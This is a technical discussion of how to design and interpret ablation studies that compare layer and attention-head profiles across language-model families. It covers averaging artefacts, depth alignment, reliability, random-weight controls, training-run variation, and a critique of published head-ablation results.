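An average ablation profile can be flat even when every prompt depends on a single layer. Suppose a ten-layer model is tested on ten equally common types of prompt, each of which depends on a different layer. Ablating that layer raises the loss by 1 nat on that type and has no effect on the others. The average effect is then $1/10 = 0.1$ nats at every layer, so the profile would pass any equivalence test for flatness.

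A separate profile for each prompt type reveals the peaks. With 100 prompts per type and a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error is 0.1 nats, so a 1-nat peak is easy to see. If the types are unknown, the researcher can group prompts by features such as the distance between the names or the position of the answer. Averages can also hide differences between heads in a layer, token positions, or training runs, and each of these needs its own breakdown.

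Breakdowns can create false peaks, for the same reason that Huang's top-ranked heads had to be tested on held-out prompts. The researcher should therefore choose each type's peak layer on half the prompts and measure its effect on the other half.

*What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) reports an ablation experiment in which an average would have hidden two large effects. A language model repeatedly rewrites a ring of tokens, choosing each token from its neighbours. Ignition is how often a change to one token spreads around the ring. At one training checkpoint, with a block of early attention layers already ablated, ignition was 0.581. Ablating one more layer lowered it to 0.397, while ablating a different one raised it to 0.781. The two results average 0.589, which would suggest that the extra ablations did almost nothing.

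Vera Zúñiga proposes comparing the variation that an average removes with the variation it is supposed to describe. In the ten-layer example, the effects at each layer range from 0 to 1 nat across prompt types, but the average is the same at every layer. The average is therefore a poor summary of where the model does its computation.

### Comparing models of different depth

The layers of a 12-layer model have no natural pairing with those of a 24-layer model, and each of the usual methods of aligning them changes the profiles.

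| Method | Main distortion |
| --- | --- |
| Relative depth | Separates functions that occupy the same layer number in both models |
| Interpolation between layers | Lowers narrow peaks and adds points without adding data |
| Averaging within depth bins | Shrinks a single-layer peak more in the deeper model |
| Summing within depth bins | Raises the profile of the deeper model and ignores compensation between layers |

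Relative depth is usually computed as $\ell/L$ for layer $\ell$ of $L$. The first layer is then at 0.08 in a 12-layer model and 0.02 in a 48-layer model, which misaligns the large first-layer effect that many models share. Using $(\ell-1)/(L-1)$ aligns the first and last layers. But if a function needs two earlier steps and appears at layer 3 in both models, it is at 0.18 in one and 0.04 in the other. Plotting the profiles against both absolute and relative depth shows whether a mismatch depends on the depth scale.

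Interpolation estimates the effect between two layers from the effects at those layers. In the six-layer model A, layers 3 and 4 have effects of 3.0 and 0.3, so a point halfway between them gets 1.65. If the common grid includes that point but misses layer 3, the peak shrinks by nearly half. Interpolating both profiles to 100 points also makes their correlation look far more certain than it is, because the evidence still comes from six layers.

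With six bins, each bin holds two layers of a 12-layer model and four of a 24-layer model. Averaging within bins reduces a single-layer peak of 1 nat to 0.5 in the 12-layer model and 0.25 in the 24-layer model, so the deeper model looks flatter. Summing keeps the peak at 1 in both, but if every layer has an effect of 0.1, each bin totals 0.2 in the 12-layer model and 0.4 in the 24-layer model. The sum also doesn't predict the effect of removing the whole bin, because redundancy and self-repair can make the joint damage much larger than the sum.

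*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) aligns 15 models by relative depth, samples seven depths from 0.10 to 1.00, and fits a straight line to each profile. The profiles measure how much fine-tuning changes a model's activations, not damage from ablation. Seven samples leave out 17 layers of a 24-layer model. This matters little if the profile is smooth, but the samples could miss a narrow ablation peak.

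The slope was positive in 189 of 190 standard training runs, meaning that later layers changed more. The last layer accounted for 42% of the total change in BERT-base and 99% in GPT-2 medium. Because the slope can be positive whether the change rises gradually across layers or jumps at the last one, Billa describes the width of each profile separately.

### Shape, level and noise

The correlation between two profiles measures how similar their shapes are and ignores level. If a model has one tenth of model A's effect at every layer, the two profiles correlate perfectly, even though model A loses 3.0 at layer 3 and the other model loses 0.3. The average absolute difference also reflects level, so a comparison should report both measures.

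One large effect can dominate a correlation. If two 12-layer models both have an effect of 5 at layer 1 and unrelated effects with a standard deviation of 0.1 at the other layers, the correlation is about 0.99. A rank correlation is less affected, but it still averages about 0.23 because layer 1 comes first in both rankings. Recalculating without layer 1 shows how much of the agreement depends on that layer.

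When a profile is flat, its correlation with another reflects little except noise. When it is exactly constant, the correlation is undefined, but faulty code may still return a number. Vera Zúñiga found a ranking routine that broke ties by list position. It had reported a correlation of 0.829 between 24 values, all exactly zero, and another measurement. If broken hooks produced exact zeros at every layer in two families, the same routine would report a perfect correlation.

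Noise usually lowers correlations. The reliability of a profile is the share of its variation between layers that is real rather than noise. If profiles A and B have reliabilities $\rho_A$ and $\rho_B$ and independent errors, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

If two profiles have a true correlation of 0.9 and are measured with reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.8, the expected observed correlation is $0.9 \times \sqrt{0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 0.44$. Two families with very similar profiles would therefore look only moderately alike, and even identical true profiles would have an expected correlation of only 0.49.

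To estimate a profile's reliability, the researcher can split the prompts in half at random, compute a profile from each half, and correlate the two. If that correlation is $r$, the reliability of the profile from all the prompts is about $2r/(1+r)$. A flat profile tends to have low reliability because it has little real variation to measure, so a low correlation between a flat profile and a peaked one is especially hard to interpret.

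Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{\rho_A\rho_B}$ estimates the true correlation, but the estimate can be unstable and may exceed 1. Using more prompts is a better remedy. Ten times as many would raise a reliability of 0.3 to about 0.81 and the expected correlation from 0.44 to 0.72. The number of layers still limits precision. With 12 layers, an observed correlation of 0.44 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.18 to 0.81, even if we optimistically assume that layers are independent.

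Shared noise can have the opposite effect. If both families are tested on the same 100 prompts and a few unusual prompts produce the same accidental peak in both profiles, the correlation will be too high. Correlating family A's profile from one half of the prompts with family B's profile from the other half avoids this.

### Similarity that the procedure creates

Two profiles can be reliably alike because the same procedure or general architecture would produce that shape in almost any model. One way to check is to run the whole analysis on models that have not learned the task.

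Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed two such tests for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that seem to matter for a classifier's answer. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, all at once, one layer at a time, or cumulatively from the output downwards. In the second, they trained networks on randomly permuted labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. A map that explains what a network learned should change in both tests. Maps from one popular method, Guided Backpropagation, stayed almost the same when the weights were randomised, and resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model.

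For some other methods, the result depended on how Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity. With absolute values, the maps from trained and randomised networks still looked alike, but when the signs were kept, the correlation fell to about zero. The same could happen with ablation profiles. If ablating layer 5 hurts one model and helps another by the same amount, absolute values would make the two models look the same at that layer.

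Comparison with a random network can also show whether a score that beats chance depends on training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests this for probes that classify the sentiment of film reviews. Probes on every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the same analysis run on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Accuracy above chance was therefore weak evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. The trained layers may still have been better, since a non-significant result can again reflect low power, and their advantage over the random copies rose in later layers.

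The appropriate control depends on the suspected cause of the similarity.

| Control | What it preserves | What a surviving profile suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New random weights | Architecture, tokenizer and prompts | The shape doesn't require training |
| Trained weights shuffled within each matrix | Also the sizes of each layer's weights | The shape depends on weight sizes, not their arrangement |
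| Answers shuffled across prompts | The trained model and all its activations | The shape doesn't depend on the right answers |

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes weight shuffling as an alternative to new random weights. Shuffling is useful for ablation because it preserves differences in weight size between layers. Training may enlarge the weights of some layers, so that removing those layers causes a larger disturbance, and new random weights would erase that difference.

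Logit difference is a poor metric for ablating an untrained model. Its average is near zero on the Anna and Paul prompts, so the model's profile will be flat near zero. A peaked profile in the trained model would look different from this even if its shape came entirely from the architecture. KL divergence from the intact model's predictions avoids this problem, because ablation can change an untrained model's predictions. With this metric, early layers may have larger effects than late ones simply because more layers follow them and can propagate the change. If trained models from two families show the same decline across layers as their untrained versions, the similarity is little evidence of what they learned.

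Shuffled answers take less compute because they need no new model. The researcher scores each prompt against the answer to another prompt and recalculates the profile from the saved logits. If the metric is log-probability, a profile similar to the original would suggest that the ablations lower the probability of names in general. Logit difference is less useful because randomly swapping the right and wrong names makes the expected effect zero at every layer.

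Gahtan and colleagues found that their similarity score, effective depth, depends strongly on architecture. The score estimates how many distinct states the residual stream passes through. Their reference value for $L$ layers with unrelated updates is $2L/(L+1)$, which is below 2 at any depth. Dividing by the number of layers gives $2/(L+1)$, or about 0.06 for 32 layers and 0.03 for 64. All deep models would therefore score close to zero, which could look like evidence that they waste most of their layers.

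Models with random weights scored similarly to trained ones. The two scores for OLMo-2-7B were 0.036 and 0.037, and the largest gap among nine models was 0.018, for a Qwen3.5 model (0.045 trained, 0.063 random). Training did have some effect, since the trained score fell outside the range of the random ones in all seven architectures that Gahtan and colleagues tested with five random seeds. The differences were reliable but mostly small, so a comparison needs a margin as well as a significance test.

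*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient for validating a method, because a method can respond to the weights and still be uninformative. The results also depend on the inputs. Guided Backpropagation passed when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. An ablation study should therefore run its controls on the same prompts as its main comparison. Comparing trained and untrained models tests only whether training adds something, a limit that *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) states for its own random-weight models. This comparison can't show that two trained families learned the same mechanism.

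Profiles can also look alike because of how the models were trained. Billa's nearly universal positive slope might arise because standard training makes larger updates to later layers. To test this, Billa fine-tuned five models again with relative update sizes equalised across layers. The slope remained clearly positive in 12 of 20 combinations of model and training objective, and vanished or reversed in the others. The original profiles therefore looked alike partly because later layers had received larger updates.

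### Varying the procedure and the model separately

Vera Zúñiga's test separates effects of the measuring procedure from effects of the model by changing one while holding the other fixed. In one example, the self-feeding ring of Pythia 410M freezes around a single token as the sampling temperature falls and the model's choices become less random. Vera Zúñiga found the transition between temperatures of 0.4343 and 0.4391 and at first thought it was a property of language models.

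At the lowest temperature, a newline filled about 74% of the ring. Adding one start token to the same model's input reduced this to 24%. Two models trained to fill in missing tokens, which is what the ring requires, showed no transition. Vera Zúñiga concludes that the transition comes from the procedure. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because GPT-2 medium showed no transition even under the original procedure. The transition seems to require a particular combination of procedure and model.

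Another measurement from the ring, the rate at which a one-token change spreads, is useful for comparing stages of one model's training but nearly useless for comparing different models. Within Pythia 410M, it rose from −0.02 to 0.18 over training while the procedure stayed fixed. Across ten different models, it varied by only 0.051, and the ranking of the models had a stability of 0.030 between random seeds. When the same models were ranked by the share of the ring held by the most common token, the stability was 0.848, and the ranking agreed fairly well across versions of the procedure (a correlation of 0.75).

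A researcher can compute ablation profiles for at least two families with at least two replacement methods, then compare the correlations between families with those between methods. Suppose the mean-ablation profiles of Llama and OLMo correlate at 0.9, but Llama's mean-ablation and zero-ablation profiles correlate at only 0.3. If the profiles are reliable, the replacement method affects their shape more than the family does, and the 0.9 is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. If the zero-ablation profiles of the two families also correlated at 0.9, the similarity would hold under both methods, but the researcher would still need untrained versions of both models to see whether training produced it.

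## Designing a comparison that can attribute a difference to architecture

If two models' ablation profiles differ by more than the noise under several replacement values, the difference is real, but the models' architectures need not be the cause.

Each model family combines many choices, such as architecture, training data, tokenizer, size, depth and training recipe. In the comparison by Xu, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B have about the same number of parameters but differ in architecture, data and tokenizer. OLMoE's architecture and data are similar to OLMo's, but it replaces each MLP with 64 experts. This gives it 7 billion parameters in total, of which about 1 billion are active for any one token.

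When models differ in several ways at once, it is easy to attribute a difference in results to the wrong factor. Xu reports that 43% to 78% of the heads in models of this size attend mainly to the first token, and relates the variation to training data and to whether the model uses a mixture of experts. But Pythia is the only one of the three models trained on the Pile and also the only one with its architecture, so the same numbers would fit an architectural explanation of its difference from OLMo.

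### What each design can show

The table ranks four designs from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What a difference can show | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two released models | These two models differ | Anything in the bundle, or chance variation between training runs |
| Several released models per family | The difference recurs within the families | Anything the members of a family share |
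| Families with repeated training runs | The difference exceeds ordinary variation between runs | Anything the runs of a family share |
| Models trained alike except for one feature | The feature matters, given the rest of the recipe | Chance variation, unless there are repeated runs |

Adding prompts doesn't move a study to a lower row of this table, because a comparison of one Pythia model with one OLMo model still has only one model per family, even with 10,000 prompts.

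Kousar and Zia tested three sizes of MambaVision, and ablating any one block did little harm in all three, so this robustness is not specific to one checkpoint. But the three sizes share their state-space layers, the placement of those layers before attention, their convolutional early stages and their training recipe. Kousar and Zia say they cannot tell which of these produces the robustness.

Changing only one feature is hard because other quantities change with it. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan et al., 2026) examines what a transformer loses without its MLPs. Deleting them also removes parameters, computation and depth of processing, so the study compares a 20-layer attention-only model with three standard ones.

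| What the standard model matches | Its layers | Its parameters (millions) | Its advantage in loss (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth | 20 | 87 | 0.470 |
| Training computation | 9 | 43 | 0.263 |
| Parameters | 4 | 24 | 0.0055 |

How much removing MLPs appears to hurt performance depends almost entirely on what the comparison holds fixed. This would make it hard to choose models for an ablation study. The two models with equal depth have comparable layers but differ in performance. The two with equal parameter counts perform nearly equally, but one has 20 layers and the other has 4.

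Ndubuaku and colleagues also tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of model. The best rates differed by a factor of two with one optimiser and a factor of four with another, so a shared rate would have put one kind of model at a disadvantage.

The effect of a feature can also depend on the rest of the training recipe, so a result from one recipe may not hold under another. In an experiment with small models that learn from a larger one, *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs* (2026) reports almost identical losses for pre-norm and post-norm models when all layers trained together (2.7603 and 2.7607). When training added layers gradually, post-norm had the lower loss (2.7330, against 2.7658 for pre-norm).

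Even when training is controlled, the ablation itself needs controls. *SiameseNorm* (2026) proposes an architecture that repeatedly normalises one of its residual streams, and reports that removing a layer increases loss more in this architecture than in a pre-norm baseline. The paper interprets this as a sign that the layers contribute more. But repeated normalisation also keeps the stream from growing, so removing a layer may change a larger fraction of it than in the baseline. A size-matched control would help separate the two explanations.

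### OlmPool

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation*, describe the most useful set of models for this purpose. OlmPool, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), consists of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. All of them saw the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer and learning-rate schedule, followed by 10 billion tokens of training on long texts. The models vary in four features on which the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families disagree:

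- Normalisation, which covers both the place of the norm (sublayer input or output) and "QK norm", an extra normalisation of the queries and keys.
- Grouped-query attention, with 4 to 32 sets of keys and values per layer.
- The length of the texts in pretraining, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.
- Sliding windows, which restrict three of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens.

Bertsch and colleagues built the set of models to study long texts. At 32,000 tokens, the models scored between 29.9 and 56.4 on the HELMET benchmark, although they were hard to tell apart on short texts. The features also interact. Sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by an average of 9 points in models with it.

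The attention sink also depended on these features. Bertsch and colleagues measured how much attention goes to the first 100 visible tokens of long documents. Models with QK norm put less attention there. Among models without it, those with sliding windows put less there in their full-attention layers. All the models had the same training data, so data cannot explain these differences, as it could in a comparison of the released Llama 3 and Olmo 3. An ablation that treats the first token carelessly could therefore do different amounts of damage in two models that differ only in QK norm. Models with stronger sinks also did better on long texts ($R^2 = 0.38$), but QK norm affects both sink strength and long-text performance, so the correlation doesn't show that sinks help.

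Bertsch and colleagues compared attention patterns but did not ablate heads. An ablation study on OlmPool could determine whether grouped-query attention makes single heads look more important, or whether sliding windows concentrate copying in the full-attention layers. It couldn't measure the effects of data, tokenizers, experts or state-space layers, because these don't vary within OlmPool.

OlmPool also has weaknesses. The shared learning rate may suit some architectures better than others, as experiments by Ndubuaku and colleagues suggest. Models with grouped-query attention have fewer attention parameters, so most of them have wider MLPs to compensate. Bertsch and colleagues found hardly any sign of "retrieval heads", which fetch facts from earlier in a text, possibly because the models are too weak. Scores on retrieval tasks could therefore be too low to reveal differences between architectures.

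### Variation between training runs

Runs that differ only in random seed also produce different models. In OlmPool's four pairs of models that differ only in initialisation, scores differed by up to 58% of the whole pool's range on short-text benchmarks and up to 17% on long-text benchmarks. In the experiment by Ndubuaku and colleagues, the standard model led by about 0.005 nats in two of three seed pairs. In the third, one run became unstable near the end of training, which put the attention-only model ahead by 0.049 nats, so training only that pair would have produced the opposite result.

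Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, measured how consistently attention heads reappear across runs. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, with 50 runs of each for models of 2, 4 and 8 layers and 5 runs for 12 layers. Their stability score for head $h$ in run $m$ is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m} \max_{j}\; \text{sim}(h, j)$$

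where $j$ ranges over the heads in the same layer of run $n$, and $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the two attention patterns, averaged over prompts. In an 8-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were the least stable in general, and the dip was larger in deeper models. In later layers, the unstable heads also tended to matter more to the model than other heads in the same layer.

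Differences between two families in the middle of the network are therefore the most likely to arise from a change of seed alone. The scores may even be too high, since two heads that both send nearly all their attention to the first token match almost perfectly whatever else they do. Training with a different form of weight decay, which penalises large weights, made heads considerably more stable, so a measure of stability from one family may not apply to another trained with a different recipe.

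Similar attention patterns don't guarantee similar ablation effects, and there is little direct evidence on the effects. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, trained a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters to track nested brackets, then retrained it with four more seeds. After aligning each new run with the original, McCann ablated its eight heads and two MLPs one at a time. The runs computed almost the same function, yet their ablation effects correlated with the original's at only 0.52 to 0.69. Each correlation is imprecise because it covers only ten components. The weights also aligned poorly, so McCann may have paired some heads wrongly. Still, if two runs of one architecture can correlate at 0.6, a correlation of 0.6 between Llama and OLMo is no evidence that their architectures differ.

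McCann also studied nine seeds of Pythia 70M, but ablated layers in only one, to test a fast approximation. The study therefore doesn't show how much layer profiles vary between Pythia seeds. It does compare the residual stream across all nine. A dictionary of directions learned from one seed reconstructed the inner layers of another worse than a constant would. After a rotation fitted to a batch of activations, it recovered 85% to 99% of the variance. A researcher who ablates a direction must therefore find or align it separately in every run. Ablating a whole head or layer doesn't have this problem, because it removes the full output whichever coordinates the model uses.

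*PolyPythias* (2025) provides the models needed to fill this gap, with ten runs at each of five Pythia sizes. If the correlations between layer profiles of different Pythia runs ranged from 0.55 to 0.85, a Pythia–OLMo correlation of 0.60 would be unremarkable, but one of 0.10 would need an explanation.

### Matching inputs, skill and interventions

Some differences between released models are within the researcher's control even without any training.

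Xu uses only words that are single tokens in every tokenizer, which also keeps positions aligned across the models. This narrows the vocabulary and may favour common words. The 500 name-completion prompts use only 42 names, 6 places and 6 objects. Adding a few items with longer names can show whether the result depends on this restriction.

Instruction-tuned models take their input in a chat template, a wrapper of fixed text and special markers around the user's message. Templates differ in length and sometimes insert a default instruction, so the same question becomes a different input in each family. Comparing base models avoids this problem. If the claim concerns instruction-tuned models, the researcher can run each family with its own template and again on plain text, and check whether the difference between families appears in both runs. The start token must also be handled the same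 way in both families, because many attention heads attend to it.

Xu's models had similar intact logit differences (4.00 for Pythia, 3.64 for OLMo and 3.95 for OLMoE), but OLMoE's accuracy was far lower, at 58.6% compared with 90.4% for Pythia and 87.8% for OLMo. A comparison therefore has to match the models' skill on the metric that the profile uses. Keeping only the prompts that every model answers correctly selects prompts that are easy for the weakest model. Where intermediate checkpoints are public, the researcher can instead choose ones with equal scores, though the models will then have had unequal amounts of training.

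Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose precision falls as numbers get larger. It can only represent multiples of about 0.03 between 4 and 8, and multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32. If one family's logits lie near 20 and another's near 5, rounding hides small effects on single prompts in the first family but not in the second. Kousar and Zia used 32-bit numbers throughout, and running their full pipeline without an ablation changed no predictions and gave a KL divergence of $8 \times 10^{-7}$.

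Ablating one head removes 8.3% of the heads in a layer with 12 but 3.1% in a layer with 32. Suppose a layer contributes 3.0 to the logit difference in both models, split evenly among its heads. Ablating one head then lowers the logit difference by 0.25 in the first model and 0.09 in the second, so the model with more heads shows smaller per-head effects even though the split is even in both. Removing a quarter of the heads, 3 of 12 or 8 of 32, lowers it by 0.75 in each model, provided that the effects are additive. The fairest plot shows damage against the fraction of heads removed, with many random groups of heads at each fraction.

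### Layer type and depth in hybrid models

Comparing attention and state-space layers within a single hybrid model avoids differences in data, tokenizer and training, but layer type can still be confounded with position. In MambaVision, attention blocks always follow state-space blocks within a stage, so the greater damage from removing all the attention blocks could reflect their type or their position. Kousar and Zia's size-matched controls can't separate these explanations, because each control acts at the same position as the ablation it is matched to.

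Comparing neighbouring blocks doesn't reliably separate the effect of block type from that of position either. In the third stage of the smallest model, damage rises from 0.12 points at the last state-space block to 1.13 at the attention block after it, which suggests that type has a large effect. At the boundary between stages, where the order of types reverses, damage barely changes, from 0.29 points at an attention block to 0.26 at the state-space block after it, which suggests almost no effect. Image resolution also changes at that boundary, so the second comparison doesn't isolate type. Statistical adjustment for position within a stage can't separate the two effects, because the two types never occupy the same position.

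Training the same blocks in another order would separate the explanations. With S for state-space and A for attention, and invented numbers:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage in the order S, S, A, A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Damage in the order A, A, S, S, if only position matters | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Damage in the order A, A, S, S, if only type matters | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

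The two explanations predict the same results for the original model and different results at every position of the reordered one. Real results would probably fall between the two predictions, since blocks can learn different functions at different positions. Kousar and Zia recommend hybrids with randomised placement, which would show how much the effect of block type varies with position. Hybrids that interleave the types, for example with attention in every fourth layer, are a partial substitute because each attention layer has state-space layers on both sides.

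### A worked design: does output normalisation flatten head profiles?

Olmo 3 normalises the output of each sublayer and Llama 3 does not, which is a plausible reason to expect flatter ablation profiles in Olmo. The norm gives each layer's attention output a fixed length, apart from a learned gain. This keeps a layer from dominating just by writing a much larger vector, and a strong head has to share the fixed length with the other heads in its layer. But the learned gains could restore large differences between layers, so Olmo's profiles may not be flatter.

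"Post-norm" is ambiguous because it can also mean normalising the whole residual stream after the addition, as the original transformer did. *Transforming Rank* (2026) reports that this keeps each layer's update at a constant size relative to the stream, whereas normalising the sublayer's input or output lets that relative size fall with depth. Results for that kind of post-norm therefore don't answer the question about Olmo.

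OlmPool contains two suitable pairs of models. The models in each pair share their initialisation and differ only in whether the norm acts on the sublayer's input or output. One pair resembles Olmo, with sliding windows and 32 sets of keys and values per layer. The other resembles Llama, with full attention and 8 sets. Using both pairs helps show whether an effect depends on the rest of the architecture. All four models have QK norm, because training consistently diverged when output normalisation was used without it, so the answer will apply only to models with QK norm. The four pairs that differ only in initialisation provide a baseline for judging the size of any difference.

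The researcher uses the Anna and Paul prompts and Huang's word-copying task, with another word from the list as the wrong answer. Both tasks are simple enough for models with little training. If the logit differences of the two intact models in a pair are more than 10% apart, the researcher looks for better-matched checkpoints among the 38 public ones for each model.

Each model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32). The researcher ablates each head by replacing its contribution with its mean at every token except the first. In models with output normalisation, the researcher does this twice, once after the norm with the norm's scale frozen and once before the norm. The ablation after the norm is the main measurement because it doesn't rescale the other heads.

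**Measure.** Half the prompts serve to pick the ten heads with the largest effects, and the other half to measure them. The height of the peak is

$$P = \frac{\bar e_{\text{top}} - \bar e_{\text{rest}}}{M_{\text{intact}}}$$

where $\bar e_{\text{top}}$ is the average effect of the ten heads, $\bar e_{\text{rest}}$ is the average effect of the other heads in the same layers, and $M_{\text{intact}}$ is the intact logit difference. If these are 0.42, 0.02 and 4.0, then $P$ is 10%. A flatter profile has a smaller $P$.

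As a control, the researcher applies size-matched perturbations to the ten heads to test whether the peak reflects lost content. GPT-2 small, which has a clear peak on the copying task, serves as a positive control. The researcher also removes the ten heads together and compares the damage with that from removing each of 100 random groups from the same layers. One random group is not enough. In an induction experiment on Pythia 1B, Xu first reported 36% accuracy after ablating one such group, but eight further draws averaged 8%.

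**Sample size.** With 2,000 prompts per task, 1,000 are left for measurement. If a head's effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of $\bar e_{\text{top}}$ is at most 0.016, or 0.4% of an intact score of 4.0. The number of training runs is the tighter limit. Let $d_1, \dots, d_4$ be the differences in $P$ within the four pairs that differ only in initialisation. The typical difference between two runs is then

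$$s = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{4}\textstyle\sum_i d_i^2}$$

and the average difference over the two main pairs has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{2}$. With only four pairs to estimate $s$, the 95% interval extends $2.78\,s/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.96\,s$ on either side. If the four differences are 0.5, −1.0, 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points, $s$ is 1.06, and the average has to be at least 2.1 points from zero to be significant. More prompts would hardly change this. None of the four pairs combines input normalisation with QK norm, so the calculation assumes that such models vary about as much as the others.

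Before running the main pairs, the researcher records a prediction that output normalisation will lower $P$ by at least 3 points, averaged over both tasks. Ndubuaku and colleagues similarly predicted that the standard model's advantage on web text would be 0.02 to 0.05 nats, and then measured 0.040. They also reported that an earlier prediction, about which kinds of text would show the largest gap, was wrong.

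| Result | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| $P$ falls by at least 3 points, and the 95% interval excludes zero | Output normalisation flattens head profiles in models with QK norm |
| $P$ falls only when the ablation acts before the norm | The rescaling during the ablation flattens the profile |
| $P$ falls, but removing the ten heads together does as much damage as in the input-norm models | The function may be just as concentrated, with other heads hiding the loss of any one |
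| $P$ falls in one pair and not in the other | The effect may depend on sliding windows or grouped-query attention, or on chance |
| The 90% interval lies between −3 and +3 points | Any effect is smaller than predicted |
| The interval is too wide for any of these | Nothing yet, and the next step is to train more runs |

The fourth result would be the hardest to interpret, because each background architecture has only one pair. Training both pairs again from new initialisations would show whether the disagreement persists. It would also provide the missing estimate of how much models with input normalisation and QK norm vary. The released Olmo 3 and Llama 3 are worth measuring only after that. If their profiles differ in the same direction and by a similar amount, output normalisation could account for the difference. If they differ by much more, something else in the bundle must contribute.

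## What published comparisons show under these checks

A comparison of released models can show that two particular models differ if the ablation, metric and controls are sound, but it can't show whether the difference comes from architecture or training data. Several published studies meet some of these conditions, and their reported numbers often allow further checks.

### Name completion in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE

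Xu claims that Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE rely on different types of attention head for the same task. The study covers four tasks: completing the name in prompts like the one about Anna and Paul, naming a year that comes after a stated one, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city a person lives in.

For each task, Xu grouped heads by where they attend, ablated each group, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating random heads in the same layers. The method comes from a companion paper, in which Xu places the hook before the output projection, so the ablation removes whole heads. Choosing heads by their attention also avoids most of the bias that comes from picking the heads whose ablation caused the largest measured damage.

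On name completion, accuracy changed by these amounts (in percentage points):

| Heads ablated | Pythia | OLMo | OLMoE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Ablating a different group of heads does the most damage in each model, and attention patterns alone would not have predicted which group. One Pythia head gives the right name about 20 times as much attention as the wrong one, a stronger preference than any head has in OLMo or OLMoE. Yet ablating the five Pythia heads that most strongly prefer the right name raised accuracy.

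Xu first compared each group of heads with a single random set. Ablating the OLMo heads that attend to the repeated name lowered accuracy by 32 points, while ablating the random set raised it by 5, so Xu called the ratio of the chosen heads' effect to the random set's infinite. Ablating ten random sets then lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3. A gain of 5 points is not unusual given that spread, and using the average drop reduces the ratio to 4.8. Xu's closing list of results still gives the ratio as infinite.

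| Heads ablated | Model | Change | Ten random sets, mean ± SD | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attend to the right name | Pythia | +7 | +2.7 ± 4.0 | +4 |
| Attend to the right name | OLMo | −17 | −9.6 ± 8.8 | −7 |
| Attend to the right name | OLMoE | −18 | −0.5 ± 5.1 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name | Pythia | −33 | −4.4 ± 7.3 | −29 |
| Attend to the repeated name | OLMo | −32 | −6.6 ± 9.3 | −25 |
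| Attend to the repeated name | OLMoE | +1 | −10.6 ± 13.5 | +12 |

Xu highlights the third row, where the ratio is 34, as the study's most specific result. The ratio is so large mainly because the random sets happened to average close to zero. The excess damage in points is larger in the fourth and fifth rows. Ten draws are also too few for a test based on counting, because the smallest p-value they can give is $1/11 \approx 0.09$.

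The table still supports a difference between the models. Heads that attend to the right name matter in OLMoE, apparently do not matter in Pythia, and are not clearly distinguishable from random heads in OLMo. Heads that attend to the repeated name matter for accuracy in Pythia and OLMo, but in OLMoE they affect only the margin between the two names.

The largest contrast, −82 against +6 for previous-token heads, has weaker support because Xu's table of ten-draw controls omits these heads. Removing them damages Pythia so much that most of the effect would probably remain after a comparison with random heads, but some are in early layers, where removing random heads can also be very destructive. The ablation also removed a larger share of the heads in Pythia (8 of 128, or 6.3%) than in OLMo (9 of 256, or 3.5%).

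OLMoE's accuracy may have risen by 26 points because removing the previous-token heads made words other than the two names less likely. Even when intact, OLMoE often ranks a third word above both names. Making those words less likely would raise accuracy even if the preference for one name over the other stayed the same.

Xu also ablated two of Pythia's groups together, the heads that attend to the right name and those that attend to the repeated name. Accuracy fell by 53 points, about twice the 26-point total from ablating each group separately, and the average logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47. Heads that seem unhelpful when ablated alone can therefore matter when others are missing. Without the same joint ablation in OLMo and OLMoE, it is hard to tell whether this backup is specific to Pythia.

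### The other three tasks

On the sequence task, a single random set was again misleading. Ablating Pythia's five chosen heads lowered accuracy by 38.1 points, while ablating the first random set lowered it by only 3.4. But ablating ten random sets lowered it by 21.0 points on average, with results ranging from a 73-point loss to a 1-point gain. In OLMo, all five chosen heads are in the first layer, and ablating them reduced accuracy from 80.5% to zero. Ablating random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average. Most of the damage therefore reflects OLMo's dependence on its first layer, though the chosen heads may also make a specific contribution.

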